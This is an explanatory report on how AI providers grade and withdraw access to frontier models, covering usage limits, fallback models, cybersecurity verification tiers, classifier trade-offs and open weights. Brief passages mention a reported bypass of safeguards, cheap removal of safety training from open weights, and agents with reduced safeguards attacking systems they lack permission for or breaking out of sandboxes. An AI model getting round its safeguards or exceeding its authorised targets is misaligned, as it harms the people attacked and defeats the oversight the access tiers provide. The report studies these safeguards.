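# Tiered and revocable access to frontier AI capabilities

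## What does it mean to grade or withdraw access to an AI model?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write text and software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models and sell access to them, but customers do not all get the same access. The price a customer pays, the country they live in, the work they do and the wording of a request can change which model answers, how fast and on what subjects. Tiered access means offering different levels of capability or priority on different conditions. Access is revocable when the supplier can withdraw it, from one person or from everyone at once.

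Whether a developer can grade or withdraw access to an AI model depends on who holds its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the mathematical parameters that let the model process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can use the model without its developer. Most frontier developers therefore keep the weights to themselves. Customers reach the model over the internet, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A model offered this way is called a hosted model, and its provider can change or stop it at any time.

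A session is one continuing conversation or task, together with the text and files it has accumulated. Its space is limited. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, the user's messages and the model's replies both take up space, and a summary carried into a new chat may leave out an earlier instruction or the exact wording of a draft. An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools, for instance to run code or send messages. An agent that stops midway can leave half-finished work in other people's systems as well as in the conversation.

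### The chain of suppliers

Two other companies often stand between the developer and the user. A cloud company runs the model in its data centres and sells access to it, and an application maker builds a product on top. The developer and each of these companies can cut off access for those further down the chain. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of current and retired models, warns that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates, so one customer can lose a model while another still has it. Two Claude models were due to be retired on 15 June 2026. Make, a service for building automated workflows, told its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow calling those models would fail until they chose a replacement.

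The links also compete with each other. Anthropic sells its own coding agent, Claude Code, and supplies the models that rival coding products run on. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) works out when a company in that position gains by serving its rivals badly. Such a motive could help explain an interruption.

### What providers grade by

Some conditions depend on who the user is. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives age and region as everyday examples. A provider can bar minors in its terms of use, or block internet addresses from countries it does not serve. In verification programmes, users prove who they are and what work they do to gain access to capabilities that providers withhold from the general public.

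Other conditions concern what the model is used for. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block those they classify as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, the blocked subjects include offensive hacking techniques and laboratory methods in biology, and harmless technical work sometimes triggers the checks. A subscriber can therefore get the full model for help with a tenancy agreement and a weaker one for a question about viruses a minute later.

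Access can also be graded by payment. In September 2026, OpenAI set daily limits for spoken conversation with ChatGPT: up to three hours on the Plus plan, up to 15 hours on a plan costing $100 a month, and no limit on the $200 plan (OpenAI, 2026). Subscribers to the cheaper Go plan also got up to three hours, but with a smaller model.

### Forms of withdrawal, from mild to severe

1. Slowing. Answers take longer to arrive. Solaiman and colleagues point out that high demand can do this to any hosted model without anyone deciding to restrict a particular user.
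2. Usage limits. The provider caps how much a customer can ask for in a given period. On its paid plans Anthropic resets one allowance every five hours and another every week. It calls the five-hour allowance a "session limit", although one piece of work may run through several of them.
3. Routing to a weaker model. A fallback model answers in place of the one the user chose. When a safeguard in Opus 5 blocks a request, Anthropic re-runs it on a less capable model and shows a notice. The conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back.
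4. Suspending an account. In 2025 OpenAI told users that it might restrict them temporarily while it looked into possible misuse, and that it would restore access if it found none.
5. Disabling a model for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, the day it received the order described in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.
6. Retiring a model. Requests to it fail from a fixed date onward. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models: on 23 November 2026 it announced that Opus 4.5 would go on 22 January 2027. It keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to offer them publicly again some day.

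This order reflects how much access the customer loses and for how long, which may not match how much harm the loss does. Retiring a model with two months' warning may harm a business less than cutting off access without notice for one afternoon.

### Three reasons for interrupting

A provider may withdraw a customer's access to a model because capacity is scarce, because it suspects danger, or because of a commercial or political decision. Customers can rarely tell the reason from the form the withdrawal takes. In June 2026 OpenAI let Plus and Go subscribers send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which their chats switched to a smaller version of the model. A Claude user whose question triggers a classifier also ends up with a weaker model. The ChatGPT subscriber only had to wait for the limit to reset, but waiting doesn't help the Claude user, who has to reword the question,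 accept the weaker answer, or persuade the provider that the work is legitimate.

The simplest reason to restrict access is scarcity. Models run on expensive chips, and a provider that receives more requests than its chips can handle must slow, limit or refuse some of them. Android Authority reported that OpenAI brought back five-hour limits for Plus subscribers on 25 August 2026 to manage its computing resources. Scarcity can also lead a provider to withdraw a model entirely. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones.

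Some restrictions on access respond to a suspected danger from a person, a request or a flaw in the model's safeguards. New evidence or a repair to the safeguards might end such a restriction, but more chips would not.

Commercial motives are harder to observe from outside, but Besanson models one of them. Suppose a provider sells its own application and also supplies the makers of rival applications. If it gives the rivals slower answers, tighter limits or an older model, some of their customers move to its own product, but it loses fees because some rivals close or change supplier. In Besanson's model, the provider discriminates when the gain from captured customers exceeds the lost fees. The gap in quality widens as the provider's profit margin on its own application rises, and narrows as rivals pay more for access or find it easier to leave. The model has a single supplier, and its numbers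 are illustrative. It shows that the incentive can exist but provides no evidence that any company has acted on it.

Real interruptions mix these motives. The same OpenAI page told free users that their limits might vary with market, system conditions, protection against abuse and individual usage, so a single limit reflects all three reasons. Anthropic lets paying customers continue past a limit if they have enabled usage credits, so a limit that rations capacity also gives the company a chance to sell more usage. The order of June 2026 was a political decision based on a suspicion of danger that Anthropic disputed.

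A practical way to classify an interruption of access is by what would end it. If spare computing capacity would end it, the problem is scarcity, and the relevant questions are about queues, prices and compensation. If evidence about the user or the safeguards would end it, the customer needs an explanation and a way to appeal. If it would end only when a company or government changed its mind, the remedies lie in contracts, competition law and limits on official power. Electricity rationing is a good precedent for handling scarcity, but it offers little guidance on how to treat a customer under suspicion.

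### From structured access to regulated tiers

The theory of graded access grew out of two OpenAI releases. In 2019 the company published its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions. In 2020 it kept the weights of the larger GPT-3 and gave approved users access through an API, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named the GPT-3 arrangement and gave a rationale for it. Shevlane argued that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool within set limits without giving them the information.

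Structured access in this sense needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, through measures such as tiers for different kinds of user, caps on queries, and blocks on people who break the rules. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. Withholding part of the information is a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could get nothing from it unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane likewise did not count GPT-2 as structured access, because the smaller versions were also worse at harmless tasks.

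The obvious objection is that this gives developers power. Shevlane replied that giving everyone a copy of a model lets them use it freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it, and that governments could set standards for who gets which capabilities. That answers the objection only where governments or another outside body actually set those standards.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described a scale of six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. More openness makes outside research easier and control harder. Developers can also choose who gets access, which is called gating. They can gate either hosted or downloadable models, but gating works much better for hosted ones. Later that year, Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, asked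 how much access outside researchers need to examine a model without spreading its dangerous capabilities. By 2025, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that it was too narrow to consider only release, because even when a model is available to everyone, some people lack the hardware, skill or language to use it.

In all of these schemes the developer normally runs the gate. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, dated September 2026, would give that job to regulators, such as national AI safety institutes. Their model has three tiers:

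| Tier | Intended for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Students, teachers, the public | Deliberately limited capability; anonymous use and open weights acceptable |
| AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers, businesses | Registration, identity checks and usage records that tighten as capability rises |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations and purposes | No public download; full logging; access can be revoked |

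Regulators would score each system on four axes: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field in which it works, and its declared use together with its safety record. Each axis points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system takes the highest:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, use and safety)

Because the highest score sets the tier, a developer cannot bring a powerful model down to Tier 1 by declaring it educational. The rule also raises the tier of some modest systems. Toh and Jain list the automation of business processes as Tier 2 work, but they place any system offered for autonomous operation in Tier 3. A mid-range agent that handles invoices overnight would then face the same regime as frontier systems for defence and aviation, although Toh and Jain warn against locking down systems that pose little risk.

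The proposal has not been tried. Toh and Jain describe its curves relating capability to permitted access as illustrative, not measured. They also accept that the scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands and require regulators to coordinate across borders. Shifting control over access from developers to the state is less new than they suggest, since Shevlane had already written about government standards. Toh and Jain add a definite rule for assigning tiers, which others can now test.

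### Why nobody can recall released weights

Every form of withdrawal described so far works because someone other than the user runs the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can run it themselves. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere remain. The developer cannot make anyone install a correction either. A leak can also end a partial release early. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman.

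Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards by retraining it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Shevlane judged that technical locks for downloaded models, such as licence keys that expire and weights that work only with a secret key, would probably be less secure than hosting the model.

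When a leading developer revokes access to its models, users lose only the capabilities that open models don't yet have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put the lead at only several months.

The same permanence protects honest users, because a copy on their own machines stays the same version and doesn't depend on a supplier. Running a large model this way is expensive, though. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, needed at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Most people who use a model of that size reach it through a hosting company, which can limit or suspend them like any other provider but can't stop them from moving to another company that serves the same weights.

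## How do providers decide which users get restricted capabilities?

A provider that runs its own model can find out who a customer is before allowing them to do riskier work. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for cybersecurity, judging the person as well as the request, because the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find security flaws in their code. That person may want to fix the flaws, or to break into a system that runs the same code. If the model treats all such requests the same way, it either obstructs honest programmers or helps attackers.

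Most programmers never need this approval. Anyone can ask Claude to review code, patch a known flaw or sort through security alerts. Vetting is for people whose legitimate work looks like an attack, or comes close to one.

### From application to approval

Penetration testers break into an organisation's systems at its request and report how they did it. Suppose a small firm of testers wants to use Claude without constant interruption from its safety classifiers. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an administrator applies once for the whole firm, from the account the firm will use for the work. The administrator shows a passport or other government-issued photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number.

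The firm then has to show that it does the work it describes. It can point to an accreditation from a recognised testing body, or to a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a test report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months, with confidential parts blacked out. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

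To be approved, the firm must attest that it carries out background checks, controls the devices its staff use and restricts outgoing network connections. Its staff must also use a phishing-resistant sign-in method, and Anthropic normally retains the firm's data to look for misuse. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed reviews. A firm that already qualifies for a lower tier gets that tier while it waits. After approval, the administrator switches on access for up to 75 members of the team named in the application.

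OpenAI similarly asks organisations what they do, which defensive tasks they plan and which account they will use. Individuals go through a government ID check and a "know your customer" check of the kind banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme and have a paid plan, although OpenAI warns that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee approval.

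The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed several grounds for refusal that have little to do with the applicant's intentions, so an honest applicant can still be refused. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capabilities elsewhere, and whether the law where the organisation operates could force it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might put the capabilities to other uses.

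### Anthropic's route from Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says this was meant to give them time to fix flaws before attackers, or the public, had a comparable model. About 50 organisations took part at first, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Another 150 joined in June, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic said at the time that it did not have strong enough safeguards for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer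 did either.

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) says the figure comes from 33 reports by some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true total is higher. The count is poor evidence for the value of the restricted model because it doesn't show how many of these vulnerabilities the same teams would have found with weaker, publicly available models.

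Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program with a single level of access, which reduced the blocks on Opus and Sonnet, models below Mythos in Anthropic's range. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three tiers include the Mythos models, so the tier determines which kinds of work the safeguards allow.

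| Tier | Who can qualify | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Penetration testing and other offensive work |
| Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house or government teams that simulate attacks; no individuals; up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, attack tools, exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems |
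| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers; up to 25 users | Attacks on those systems under test, research into the most severe techniques | Activities that Anthropic bans in every tier |

The bans that apply to everyone cover mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request that states a malicious purpose.

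Anthropic directs most power grid operators to Defense Access because they only defend their systems. Running a grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest blocks. Anthropic and the US government together review every new applicant for Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing moved into that tier without new approval for the models they already used, so it includes organisations that Anthropic selected before it wrote the current rules.

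Anthropic compared the tiers using CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each challenge under each set of safeguards. The safeguards for users without approval stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The Defense Access safeguards stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The Red Team Access safeguards stopped none, and the model completed 34.

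Those 34 successes are a 68% success rate, and ETV Bharat reports 67.6% with no safeguards. On these challenges, an approved red team is in effect using the unprotected model, so Anthropic has to rely on having chosen the right organisation and on noticing misuse. The test is less informative about Defense Access because its challenges don't measure how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate defensive work, which is the problem the programme is meant to solve. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from some permitted tasks.

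### OpenAI's route from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started with a broader group, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot based on identity checks, with a separate invitation-only scheme for researchers who needed more access. That spring it added higher levels of verification and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while only about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

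OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows what approval changed, using a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, but the same model with Trusted Access wrote one, along with a vulnerable server to try it on. The user then asked for a test of the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered a way to check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.4-Cyber, wrote a program to attack the live target and tested it on a local service.

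OpenAI's rules require the user to have permission to attack the website, but the model could not confirm this from that second request, so the decision to help depended on the earlier vetting. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable.

Since August, the two main tiers have been called Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks and advanced research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

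Blue made so little difference because it removed the separate checks around the model, but the model was still trained to refuse such requests. Red provides a model with different training. OpenAI designed the test and counted how often a model responded, so the figures measure willingness more than skill. They still show that most of the change in what a user can do comes with approval for Red, for which OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications.

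OpenAI was more cautious again with GPT-6 Astra. Before its release, OpenAI planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue users afterwards. The testers included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026), but the company wouldn't name them. By the start of December 2026, approval worked as follows:

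| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Ordinary safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
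| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue users can still use Astra, but those outside Red-approved organisations don't yet have its advanced abilities. OpenAI says it is working on extending access to them and suggests that they use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna in the meantime.

Independent researchers can now apply for less restricted access at Anthropic than at OpenAI, roughly the reverse of the situation in the spring. Anthropic's Defense Access lets approved researchers use the company's strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, with reduced blocks on defensive work, though its safeguards still stopped most of the multistage operations in Anthropic's test. At OpenAI, independent researchers can apply only for Blue, which leaves the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra in place.

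These decisions also affect competition between security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. The AI companies also have a financial interest. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it reason both to approve more customers and to avoid a scandal. Neither company has published how many applicants it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell how they balance these incentives.

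### Giving people the results without the model

A provider can avoid some of this vetting by running the restricted model on the customer's behalf. Since August 2026, businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use Claude Security, which scans their code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but they can't give Mythos other instructions. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm.

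Security companies can act as intermediaries in the same way. Under Anthropic's programme, an approved firm can apply to offer a managed service, in which its staff operate Claude and review the work, and the client sees only the finished result. Each service needs separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which the client can prompt the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes the company's comparable partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. The partner keeps access to the model and agrees the limits of each job with the client.

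This arrangement helps organisations that could never pass the vetting themselves, such as a hospital with no security team. It doesn't entirely remove the problem of intent, because an attacker could have somebody else's code scanned and use the list of flaws. Anyone can obtain a copy of open-source code, for example, so the provider or its partner still has to check that the client has a right to the results.

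### Biology needs separate approval

Approval for security work doesn't extend to other dangerous subjects. A penetration tester with Specialized Access who asks Claude about research biology faces the same safeguards as before. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI has a separate model for biology, GPT-Rosalind. Keeping the fields apart makes sense if vetting is meant to test competence and purpose, since a penetration-testing certificate isn't evidence that someone needs laboratory methods.

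The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposed a framework for managed access to biological AI tools in January 2026. Under it, riskier tools require more thorough checks on users. The cyber programmes follow much the same principle. Anthropic asks independent researchers for photo ID and a description of their work, asks testing firms for professional credentials, and involves the US government for the highest tier. OpenAI also varies its requirements by model, which is why a Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol than from GPT-6.2 Astra.

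Matching checks to risk helps a provider decide where to focus its effort, but even a thorough check may not predict what someone will do with the model.

### What identity reveals about intent

Identity checks can expose a false name, a nonexistent company or a claimed career with no record behind it. They also discourage misuse, because a person who has shown a passport and accepted monitoring is easier to find afterwards. But credentials are evidence only of past work and skill. A qualified tester may still have debts, a grudge or a client who has lied about owning the system under test.

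Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and a provider's screening rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones. The provider would reject nine attackers and 999 honest applicants, and approve one attacker and 8,991 honest users. This greatly lowers the odds that an approved user is malicious, but it may not be enough if one person with an unprotected model can do serious damage. Stricter checks might catch the last attacker, but they would probably also exclude more honest applicants, especially those without an employer or formal certificates.

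OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse and also relies on other safeguards. Which safeguard helps depends on how the checks fail.

Someone who steals an approved account gets its owner's access. To guard against this, OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device holding a credential that can't be copied. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic has concentrated on API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model. On its Defense Access tier, these keys expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, the tier will no longer accept them, and customers will have to use a sign-in system that doesn't depend on a long-lived secret.

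None of this stops an insider, because an insider is authorised to use the account. The first defence against insiders is to limit who gets access, and Anthropic does this much more strictly in the higher tiers. Defense Access has no default limit on the number of users in an organisation, and on a Team plan, which is meant for smaller groups, it applies to every user. Anthropic may therefore know very little about the person sending a request, even though it has vetted their employer and the colleague who applied.

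The second defence against an insider is monitoring, which depends on keeping records. Anthropic requires human review of automated warnings by default. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support this review, so most Bedrock customers can't join the programme. Some organisations don't want an AI company to store details of their weaknesses. Anthropic lets organisations already exempt from data retention on its Fable or Mythos models use the programme for internal work without data retention. This protects their secrets but leaves Anthropic with less to examine if one of their employees turns out to be an attacker. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control, while maintaining safeguards against misuse.

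Vetting users also doesn't control how the model itself behaves. An agent working for an honest tester might attack systems it doesn't have permission to attack. When it launched Daybreak Blue and Red, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something its user or developer didn't intend. The company encourages customers to use a setting that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen, and advises them to keep the agent away from the open internet and sensitive systems. These measures would also help against careless users, but they depend largely on customers adopting them.

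### How approved users lose access

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an approval at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A firm that uses its access to serve clients without permission also risks removal. If an organisation on Red Team or Specialized Access exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces automatically lose access to the programme until the number of users comes back within the limit.

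Individuals can lose OpenAI's approval to use Daybreak if they turn off the required account security or have no qualifying hardware key. They keep their chats and ordinary access to ChatGPT. To get Daybreak back, they have to fix the problem, prove their identity again and submit a new application, which OpenAI may refuse.

Both programmes give little explanation or chance to appeal to people they reject or remove. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt at verification, but its support staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

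OpenAI withdrew access from individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected by a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised for the disruption, but those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of getting access back.

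## How can one model offer different capabilities to different users?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. Anyone could use Fable, which had extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations that Anthropic had vetted could use Mythos, which had some of those safeguards lifted.

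This design lets Anthropic remove safeguards one field at a time. At launch, Anthropic planned to give some biologists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity ones. The company can also adjust the safeguards without retraining the main model, as it did within weeks of the launch. The drawback is that the public version still has the dangerous abilities. As Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out, Fable without its safeguards would be as good at hacking as Mythos.

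OpenAI relies more on separate training. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

### What happens to a blocked request

Suppose a researcher working on gene therapy asks Fable how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus. Gene therapies use simple viruses to carry genes into cells, so this is an ordinary question in the field. Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models predicted such effects better than specialised protein models, and warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

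Safety classifiers check each exchange as it happens for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). They check the model's output as well as the request, so they can also stop a harmful answer to a question that looks harmless.

If a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's own apps, a weaker Opus model answers instead of Fable, and the researcher sees a notice naming that model. A program that calls Fable through the API receives only a refusal by default, with a category giving the reason. Its developer can write code to try another model or ask Anthropic to switch models automatically. If the developer does neither, an agent may stop at the first block.

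The fallback model depends on the subject of the request. In June, Opus 4.8 handled all the blocked requests. By November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, biology questions went to the newer Opus 5 but cybersecurity questions still went to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A fallback model has to be useful in a field without being dangerous in it, which may be why Anthropic didn't use its newest Opus model for everything.

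As a result, Fable 5's abilities vary by subject. It scored about as well as Mythos 5 on subjects that didn't trigger the classifiers, and about as well as Opus 4.8 on those that did. When Anthropic turned off the fallback and blocked flagged requests, Fable made no progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test, so it shows how they affect an ordinary user but is weak evidence of how well they would stop a determined attacker.

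Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which is why it introduced a 30-day retention period for data from Mythos-class models.

### Why Anthropic blocks harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a range of cybersecurity requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Building a chain of exploits is at the harmful end, while finding vulnerabilities is ambiguous. At the time, Anthropic's classifiers were meant to block both kinds of request. They also blocked a group of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin.

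Classifiers make mistakes, and the margin makes those mistakes less dangerous. If the boundary is set well within the range of harmless requests, a request that slips just past it is unlikely to do damage. A minor jailbreak may also unlock something in the margin without reaching the abilities Anthropic most wants to protect. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users. The day after the launch, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and the system switched to the weaker model. Fable later answered the same question normally.

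Even a very accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The classifier blocks 10,098 requests, and fewer than 1% of them are harmful. For every harmful request it stops, it interrupts 101 harmless ones.

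Suppose the company widens the margin to catch the last harmful request, and the rate of false blocks rises to 5%. The classifier would then block 49,995 harmless requests, 39,996 more than before, to stop one more harmful request. If the time a user loses to each false block is worth a dollar, the wider margin is worthwhile only if that one harmful answer would have done at least about $40,000 of damage. Help with a biological weapon could do vastly more damage than that, while help with a simple attack that any other model could explain might do much less.

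A fallback model makes each false block less harmful, because a user who gets a decent answer from Opus loses less than one who gets a refusal. The company can therefore block more borderline requests. The fallback helps least for people whose work needs the stronger model.

Anthropic widened its cybersecurity block in late June, after the US government restricted both models over a reported bypass of Fable's safeguards. The company trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said, however, that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and that every weaker model it tested could reproduce the most serious result. If that is right, the new classifier interrupted programmers more often for very little extra safety. It did help satisfy the government, which lifted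 its restrictions on 30 June.

### How often Fable blocks requests

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate per request must have been lower, because one session can contain many requests. If each request has an independent chance *p* of triggering a block, the chance of at least one block in a session of *n* requests is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

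With 20 requests per session, a block rate of one request in 400 would affect about 4.9% of sessions. The 1% rate in the earlier example would affect about 18%.

The average also covers large differences between users. Fable initially switched to Opus for most questions about biology and chemistry, so a biologist could expect a switch in almost every working session, while a lawyer might never see one.

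Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| August | New biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false blocks in cybersecurity |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1: about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology |

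The August change shows how a company can reduce false blocks without simply moving the boundary between permitted and restricted content. The classifier learns that boundary from written rules. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts. It then produced new training examples, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

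After the update, people could more often get Fable's help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and healthcare professionals could use it for more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so the gene therapy researcher would probably still have got the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

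Better rules can't settle every case, because some legitimate research involves the same steps as dangerous research. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic planned to offer help with such work through trusted access instead.

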